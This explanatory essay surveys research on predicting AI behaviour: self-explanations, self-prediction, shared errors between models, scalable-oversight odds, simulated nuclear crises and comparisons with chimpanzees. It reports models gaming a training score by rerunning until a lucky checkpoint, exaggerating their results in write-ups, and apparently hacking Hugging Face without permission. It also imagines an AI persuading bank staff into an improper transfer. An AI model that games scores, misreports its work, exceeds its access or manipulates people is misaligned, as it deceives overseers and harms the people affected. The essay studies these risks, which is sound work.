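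The 80 per cent figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have done without them. Mayne and colleagues added that comparison and calculated the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about Opus 4.5 from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent, which removed 28 per cent of the errors. Across the 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations added about 12 percentage points to the accuracy of the weakest predictor and 5 to that of the strongest. With an explanation, the weakest predictor did almost as well as the second strongest did without one. An explanation can therefore make up for much of a predictor's lack of ability, at least when the choice is between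 two answers.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues found that, after reading the explanation, every predictor was wrong in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 per cent for leading models. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the principle it cited was a poor guide to its behaviour.

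Later results on open-ended tasks are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their unusual behaviour and mistakes helped five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations from two Qwen models did not help. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the strong predictors had more accuracy to lose by believing them.

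Most of these predictors were models, since experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model predictor can predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case its success doesn't show that a person could use the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested human users and model judges before and after they saw explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

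### Models that predict themselves

A model has no capability gap with itself, so if capability gaps were the only cause of unpredictability, it should forecast its own behaviour almost perfectly. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character or whether it would favour gaining wealth. The models had to reply without first reasoning in writing.

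Binder and colleagues trained two models, Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's more capable GPT-4o, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. They also trained both on examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, and tested all the models on new kinds of prompt.

| Model predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The weaker model predicted the stronger one slightly better than the stronger predicted the weaker. The difference may mean little because the models were predicting different targets, but it does not support the idea that a stronger model is harder to predict. More examples did not help GPT-4o much, and its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

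Each model still mispredicted its own answers half the time, although Binder and colleagues had turned off random word choice. The models also failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently running through its answer, which it can do for a word or two but not for a whole story. If so, the obstacle is limited computation rather than a difference in ability. A grandmaster would face the same obstacle if asked to say instantly what move they would choose after an hour's thought.

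Binder and colleagues interpreted the self-prediction advantage as evidence that models have access to facts about themselves that an outsider lacks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that inherent differences between the two models could produce the same pattern. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports a related argument that models predict each other better the more alike they are. A model would then predict itself well only because nothing resembles it more closely. The advantage also disappeared on one task in the original experiments, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

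Newer models still mispredict their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem with 623. With a short misleading statement in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten, although both had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

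Zeng and colleagues compared each model's self-predictions with a rule that always predicts the model's most common behaviour. Without this comparison, a model that changes its answer in only 5 per cent of cases can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. By this stricter measure, the best self-predictors were not simply the most capable models. Zeng and colleagues also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. After training, a Qwen model predicted a weaker Llama model better than the Llama model predicted itself.

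Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways across nine tests and compared the forecasts with the models' actual behavior. The two barely correlated (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the forecasts seem to rest on general knowledge about AI systems. Asking about the model itself mainly made the forecasts more flattering. The most advanced models showed the same pattern.

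Models still show some evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation removed 2 to 4 percentage points more of the predictors' errors than the replacement did, even when the other model was stronger. But this advantage is small compared with the errors that remain, so much of the difficulty in predicting a language model is unrelated to its being smarter than the predictor.

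### What a peer can predict

When questions have right answers, a capability gap puts a definite limit on one simple method of prediction. Suppose a predictor answers each question itself and forecasts that the target will answer the same way. If the predictor gets a share a of the questions right and the target a share b, then exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b| of the questions, and they must disagree on those. So

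match rate ≤ 1 − |a − b|

A predictor that gets 50 per cent of questions right can match a target that gets 90 per cent right on at most 60 per cent of them. Two models that each get 90 per cent right must match on at least 80 per cent. The maximum possible match falls steadily as the gap in accuracy grows, as the graded reading implies. This limit applies only to predicting the exact answer. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be confident that a strong model will, if they know roughly which tasks it can do.

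This formula gives a peer a clear advantage on the questions the target gets right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that peers increasingly share mistakes too. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so the researchers started from a measure that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

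Here, two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, we would expect them to agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities models give each option.

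One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A capable model could therefore foresee some of another's wrong answers by making the same mistakes, which a weaker model would be less likely to do. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the study did not test prediction, so this ability is only inferred from the similarity of the mistakes.

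A peer may be the best predictor of a model's errors but a poor choice for catching them, because a model can predict a wrong answer without knowing that it is wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

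Success in overseeing stronger systems depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chain of systems, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia across an Elo gap of 400. The estimated success rates were lower at larger gaps.

### Inconsistent errors on hard tasks

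Some errors are unpredictable because the model itself is inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, which an observer can learn to expect. It has high variance if its answer changes each time. Even a far more capable predictor cannot remove this variance, just as it cannot remove the entropy of an agent's choices. Hägele and colleagues called the share of total error due to variance "error-incoherence".

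This share rose with the length of the models' reasoning in science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because longer attempts at the same question also had more inconsistent errors, although their accuracy was about the same. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about being disconnected in nearly every attempt.

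Larger Qwen models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency, or variance, stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. That share can rise even when total variance falls. In a hypothetical example, variance makes up half of a small model's error of 0.40 and four fifths of a larger model's error of 0.10, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

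These results suggest that many surprising failures on hard tasks are erratic rather than clever. But the study measured errors against a known correct answer, so it doesn't show how often a model will succeed by a method nobody expected. The leading models it tested date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Most of these experiments involve short answers with no opponent, but in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Every turn, each player forecast the other's next action, and then both chose their own actions at the same time.

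The players chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 to 1000. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a first limited nuclear strike 450, and nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1000. The players saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The scores are unevenly spaced, so mistaking one level of conventional war for the next gives an error of about 10 points, while a similar mistake among nuclear options can give an error of over 100.

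| Forecaster | Average error | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low | Average tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | 6 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | 43 points too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | 55 points too high |

The averages are not a very reliable ranking of the models' skill at prediction, because the models faced different opponents and conditions. Ten of Gemini's 14 games had a fixed deadline, compared with six of Claude's, and behaviour changed sharply near deadlines. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 points in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. However, no player ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so an observer could have ruled those out on every turn.

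The worst misses came at the end of games. On the last turn of one, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional war, which scores 100. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, but this time it chose a series of nuclear strikes, which scores 725. A rule that simulates accidents by randomly escalating some actions then raised the score to 1000. Gemini's forecast was 625 points below GPT-5.2's choice, and the other 275 points of error came from the random escalation. In another game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat at 350, but GPT-5.2 chose a final warning at 950, which the accident rule also raised to 1000.

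Claude had the lowest average error but was surprised in the same way. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, it was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

These opponents were near peers, so the tournament can't show how error grows with a capability gap. It does show that a model can be hard to predict without being much more capable, if its circumstances change and its earlier behaviour stops being a guide. Before the second of its large misses, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

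## Uneven abilities in current AI and which of them lead to surprise

Anyone forecasting what an AI will do starts from a rough estimate of how capable it is. That estimate is hard to make for the leading models of late 2026 because they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

### Measurements from 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

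Simple puzzle games gave models more trouble for a while. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no stated rules or goals, all of which people can solve. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes being puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on these games even though it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The official test setup had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), keeping that reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

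The setup made an even larger difference to the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning. With the standard setup, the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off but only 17.5 per cent with a low level of reasoning. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent, again only with the setup that preserves reasoning.

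Before the launch, the test's designers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve a game, even once it could solve every game. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

Models do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the confident preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026).

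Research is also difficult for current AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

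Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models win over 90 per cent of their runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a hard strategy video game. But when Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, the leading models averaged 65 per cent, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index fell short of the standard for an employee.

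*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, but only experts can judge a research proposal, and they often disagree. Training is a likely cause of the gap, because developers can reward a model over millions of attempts when a program can score each one.

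The distinction explains much of the pattern but not all of it. Epoch's training task had a numerical score, and the models still failed, perhaps because each attempt took hours of computing. Puzzle games are as easy to mark as proofs, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games after succeeding at the mathematics. Tests of what sounds like the same ability can also give conflicting results. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on TasteVal, another test of research taste. But Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that TasteVal may mainly measure experimental design and that some answers may have leaked.

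### Why a single level predicts poorly

An Elo rating works in chess because one number captures most of what matters about a player. Suppose someone tries the same with an AI and gives it a general level of 4, on a scale where the chance of success at a task of difficulty d is

s(4 − d), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A task of difficulty 2 then has an 88 per cent chance of success. But suppose the level of 4 is an average of 6 in mathematics and 2 in judging what people want, and that success requires enough of both:

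chance of success = s(6 − mathematics needed) × s(2 − judgement needed)

In an invented example, one task needs 4 in mathematics and 0 in judgement, and another needs 0 in mathematics and 4 in judgement. Their average difficulty is the same, but the chance of success is about 78 per cent on the first and 12 per cent on the second. A forecaster who knew only the average would expect 88 per cent on both and be badly wrong about the second.

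People make a similar error because they are used to judging other people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples across 79 kinds of task, showing how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. These revisions were regular enough for a program to predict, but they were a poor guide to how language models perform. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

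A stronger model can leave people worse off than a weaker one because its good answers lead them to trust it with other questions. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model is worth using only on questions it gets right more than 90 per cent of the time. Someone impressed by its algebra might give it a set of legal questions on which it is right only 70 per cent of the time. On average, each question would then do twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. A weaker model that was bad at algebra would not have given them a reason to trust it with the legal questions.

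In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for tasks easy enough for people to rely on language models safely. They tested models on addition, anagrams, science questions and other tasks. Models made fewer errors on tasks that people found easier, but at every level of difficulty the larger models still made some errors, and people could not reliably spot them. Older models had often avoided answering, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

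The models in that study, including GPT-4, are far less capable than today's, but the mismatch persists. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person who could solve such problems would rarely fail to understand the request.

Forecasts of an AI's success improve when the forecaster breaks tasks down by the abilities they demand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate thousands of questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning, specialist knowledge or understanding of other minds they require. A statistical model that learned how one AI's success varied with these ratings could then forecast whether that AI would answer a new question correctly. The forecasts were right about 88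 per cent of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

That accuracy is less impressive for a strong model than for a weak one, since a rule that always predicts success will also do well if the model usually succeeds. The method still shows that a model's uneven abilities follow a pattern a forecaster can learn. But it predicts only whether a model will succeed. Someone might correctly forecast that a model will prove a theorem without knowing what the proof will contain.

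### Which abilities could surprise an opponent

An unexpected proof rarely upsets anyone's plans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed abilities that could give an AI power over the world: strategy, persuasion, hacking, technology research, economic productivity, and improving its own intelligence. An AI that surpassed people in one of these might only choose better among actions that people already expect, or it might be able to take actions that nobody had considered or thought possible, which are harder to prepare for.

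Superior strategy mostly helps an agent choose better among the options it already has. An organisation with a brilliant strategist but ordinary staff, money and tools is still limited to the steps open to similar organisations, such as signing contracts, forming alliances or waiting. A rival could list these steps and still miss the plan behind them. Similarly, at one point in Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team, the team could have listed all five of his legal moves without seeing the point of the one he chose.

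Economic productivity gives an AI even fewer new kinds of action. An AI that writes software at a hundredth of the usual cost can sell it and spend the money on things that are already for sale. The scale may still surprise people. For example, a company might have considered whether a competitor would buy its only supplier, and dismissed the possibility because no competitor could afford to.

Hacking adds more directly to the actions an agent can take. A security team can list break-ins as a risk, but it can't name a flaw it doesn't know about or say which systems that flaw would open. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. Break-ins are among the most familiar risks in computing, but OpenAI failed to anticipate this one.

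Technology research can create actions that belong to no known category. If a device depends on an effect that only its developer has discovered, opponents can't list it among the developer's options, and they may not believe it would work even after seeing the design. This is strong uncontainability, and technology research is the most likely of Bostrom's six abilities to produce it. However, developing a new device usually involves materials, experiments and failed prototypes, any of which an observer might notice.

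An AI that was superhuman only at improving AI would at first gain no new actions outside that field. But it would change the capability gap itself, so forecasts based on measurements of older models would go out of date sooner. There is some sign of this already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. If an observer mapped a model's weaknesses in spring, several could be gone by autumn, and the observer would not know which.

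Persuasion is harder to place, because it works through other people's actions.

### Superhuman only at persuasion

Imagine an AI that is far better than any person at persuasion and average at everything else. It can exchange messages with the employees of a bank, and it wants the bank to make an improper transfer, which three employees must approve separately. A skilled human fraudster might have a 5 per cent chance with each of them. If the three decide independently, the fraudster succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts:

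0.05³ = 0.000125

If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success with each of the three employees, it succeeds with all three one time in eight. A tenfold advantage with each employee becomes a thousandfold advantage with all three. The bank's security staff knew that three employees could approve a bad transfer, but had sensible reasons to ignore the possibility.

Every step in this plan is something a person at the bank could already do. The AI can't read an encrypted file, though it might talk someone into handing over the key. Observers could therefore list most of the dangers by asking what each employee can authorise, and reduce them by limiting those powers. The list grows with the number of people the AI can reach, and it includes inventions if the AI can recruit inventors, but it is still limited to what people can do.

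Unlike the other abilities, persuasion can also distort the forecast, because a predictor who talks to the AI may come away convinced that it is harmless. More evidence would then make the prediction worse, and adding people to the team would help only if some of them had not talked to the AI.

### Superhuman only at proofs

Suppose an AI takes a mathematical statement and returns either a Lean proof or nothing. Like AlphaGo at the board, it has no other way to act. Mathematicians could not foresee the steps of its proofs, but they could be sure that any proof Lean's checker accepted was valid.

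The Riemann hypothesis suggests that such a machine might disturb the world outside mathematics very little. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved further results by assuming it. The proof confirmed what they expected, using a method they had been unable to find. This is close to Vingean uncertainty, except that people had not known whether any human or machine would find a proof.

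Other mathematical results matter a great deal outside mathematics. Much of the internet's security depends on certain calculations being too slow for anyone to carry out. The main evidence that they are too slow is that mathematicians have looked for shortcuts and found none, but a better mathematician might find one.

The first results of this kind came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

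People who could not have found these attacks could still check at least one of them. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check. A machine-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography on which internet security relies. The models did not create these weaknesses, which come from the mathematics itself and were there before anyone noticed them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

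This superiority was narrow, since models at around the same time could hardly judge a research proposal better than a coin toss, but its effects were wide. Both companies now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings also rattled financial markets. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), one US government notice described the discoveries as a significant threat, while another on the same day described no immediate and widespread threat.

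The discoveries turned something that security planners had treated as infeasible into a practical concern. They were not a complete surprise, because cryptographers already expected quantum computers to break the existing methods one day, and the US standards agency NIST had published replacements. Planners had therefore anticipated such a break, but from a different cause and at a later date. The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the replacements, which rely on different mathematics, so organisations can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work. Similarly, the Chess.com team that drew with Magnus Carlsen in 2025 had a sound move ready when he played one it had not predicted.

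The statement leaves unclear how the work was divided between the models and their human colleagues. It also concerns what people can do with an AI's results, rather than what an AI chose to do. Even so, the imaginary proof machine could have had the same effect if someone had asked it about the right theorem. Limiting an AI to proofs restricts its own actions but not what others do with the proofs.

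### Whether limited access closes a rich domain

Arbital argues that almost all real-world domains are rich because things in the real world are so connected. Its main example is a game of chess between two people in a room. A player who wants to win can annoy the opponent, choose moves likely to fool that particular person, offer them sweets to lose, bribe the referee, or switch pieces while nobody is looking. None of these tactics appears in the rules of chess, and the list has no obvious end.

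One reply is that most of these actions require hands, money or a chance to speak. A program that can only transmit legal moves can take only the first action, picking moves that will fool its opponent. On this view, what an agent can do depends on its access and resources at least as much as on its intelligence, and people can keep a domain narrow by controlling that access and those resources.

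Several limits on AI do work this way. Kapoor and colleagues think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. In their example, clinical trials would take years even if an AI designed an excellent drug. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people in some fields adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. Such delays give observers time to see what a system does before much depends on it, but they restrain only those who need permission, such as a company selling medicine, and not someone who means to cause harm.

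Other limits hold only while the agent can't guess a password, break a cipher or persuade a cautious employee. The OpenAI models had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the ciphers in the December announcement had seemed secure because nobody had yet found the flaw. An observer who relies on such a limit is predicting how good the agent is at hacking, mathematics or persuasion, which is difficult when its abilities are uneven. For example, models that were poor at judging research proposals still contributed to discoveries in cryptography.

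Even a carefully restricted setting can leave options that its designers did not intend. Epoch AI cut off two models from the internet and gave them a single task. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers recognised the trick at once because people use it too. The scoring rule made the trick possible, and the models did not need superior ability to find it.

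Confined models don't always behave this way. In one set of ARC-AGI-3 tests, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code in a restricted environment. It built maze solvers and programs to track moving guards, and ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the model could reach those goals by playing well.

Arbital's claim therefore describes the world better than it predicts what a particular agent will do. A goal can nearly always be reached by some route that nobody has listed, but an agent needs the right abilities and access to take it. An ordinary model with a company's passwords has many more such routes open to it than even a highly intelligent AI with no money, no network connection and no one to talk to. Most companies that use AI agents give them some access of this kind because the agents would be of little use without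 it.

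## Comparisons with other species and with history

Nobody has yet dealt with an AI that is better than people at everything, so arguments about such an AI often rely on comparisons. Chimpanzees cannot foresee what people will do to their forests, and the Inca did not foresee what the Spanish conqueror Francisco Pizarro would do to their emperor. Some writers conclude that a small difference in intellect can produce strategies the weaker side could not predict.

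### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, from Read the Sequences, contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The scale he thinks AI requires starts with a mouse and then a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and continues far beyond them. He argues that the two men's brains have the same parts and differ by a few minor genetic changes at most, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

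People also did physics and reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for tasks such as chasing deer and throwing spears. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says that people can function on the Moon because learning from past experience still works there. If he is right, a capability gap can carry over into domains where nobody has yet seen the agent act. His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* mocks a sceptic who misses this. The sceptic is told that early humans have brains and language, and guesses that brains might be 50 per cent faster than natural selection and will take the lead in another eight billion years.

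The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to Yudkowsky's diagram, saying that Einstein belonged far to the right. The two men seem to have been measuring different things, since Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's but his results in physics were far beyond most people's. Measured by results, the human range is wide in chess, which has a good scale for them. The gap between an adult beginner and the best human is more than twice the gap between the best human and the best programs. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that crosses the human range. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea of ranking all minds on one line.

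The comparison is also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases, and notes that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they have far less control over leopards than people have over either species.

### How much culture explains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others who study cultural evolution attribute much of human success to accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to fish for termites with sticks, but people keep adding improvements until they have canoes or steam engines that no one could have designed alone. On this view, a person who grew up without teachers would do little that surprised a chimpanzee, because most of what makes people hard for chimpanzees to predict was developed over thousands of generations.

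A small cognitive difference could still have started this process. Richard Ngo, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, cites research on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the average length of the chain before the skill is lost is

1 / (1 − p)

The chain lasts 10 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Slightly better memory or imitation could therefore let a species keep far more of what it discovers. This seems the most convincing explanation of how a small difference in ability could produce strategies nobody foresaw, but those strategies come from accumulated knowledge and take many generations to appear.

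The AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on culture, citing children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's visual areas also fail to develop without light, though light does not supply the ability to see. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after three days of playing itself. The result shows that a program can do without culture in a closed domain where practice is fast and every game has a clear result. It is weaker evidence about building rockets, because each test takes months and uses up materials.

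*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that our ancestors' abilities improved smoothly as their brains grew, but that these improvements made little difference until learning could accumulate across generations. Nobody knows exactly how much of the later change came from brain growth and how much from accumulated learning. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns that genes and culture have shaped each other for about ten thousand generations, so a trait that distinguishes humans today may not have caused the change.

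The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in a 2018 essay on how quickly AI will improve, a question he later debated with Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so simple changes might have improved these abilities enormously. Once such abilities began to help survival, they could advance very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to grow more steadily. People could then learn from many intermediate systems, whereas chimpanzees never got to study a series of humans, each slightly more capable than the last.

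Ngo was less sure. He gave about even odds that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement. If developers overlook one for years, its discovery could produce a jump. He also thought culture might be of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough, in which case even steady selection for usefulness might lead to a sudden change. He considered this nearly as likely as the alternative, that evolution failed to select for culture.

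### Chimpanzees in competitive games

The gap between chimpanzees and people can disappear when there are only two options and neither side can use accumulated knowledge. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, had pairs of chimpanzees play versions of matching pennies on touch screens, with Left and Right buttons in place of heads and tails. One chimpanzee in each pair was the matcher and the other was the mismatcher.

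At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose the matcher earns a for a match on Left and b for a match on Right, and the mismatcher chooses Right with probability q. The matcher gains nothing by favouring either button when

(1 − q) · a = q · b, so q = a / (a + b)

If the matcher's reward is four times as large for a match on Left as for one on Right, the mismatcher should choose Right 80 per cent of the time. The mismatcher has to adjust to the matcher's rewards even though its own have not changed. The chimpanzees did this although no one told them what their opponents would receive.

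| Game | Equilibrium share of Right for the mismatcher | Chimpanzees' actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards for matches | 50% | 50% |
| Unequal rewards | 75% | 73% |
| "Inspection" game | 80% | 79% |

Two groups of people played the Inspection game under similar conditions, and their choices differed from equilibrium by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. With rewards of 4 and 1, if a mismatcher presses Right 13.5 points less often than at equilibrium, an opponent who always presses Left earns 1.34 per round instead of 0.80. If the mismatcher is 2 points short, the opponent earns only 0.88.

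The chimpanzees played many more rounds than the people, but they were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400. Other differences are harder to rule out. The chimpanzees were mothers playing their own children and had used touch screens in earlier experiments, while the people were strangers who could not talk to each other. Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees adjust more strongly to an opponent's recent choices, perhaps because they have good working memory and compete constantly in daily life. However, the statistical evidence for faster learning leaves out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) found that chimpanzees also responded to competition in another game, raising their offers over time when two of them competed for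 the same partner.

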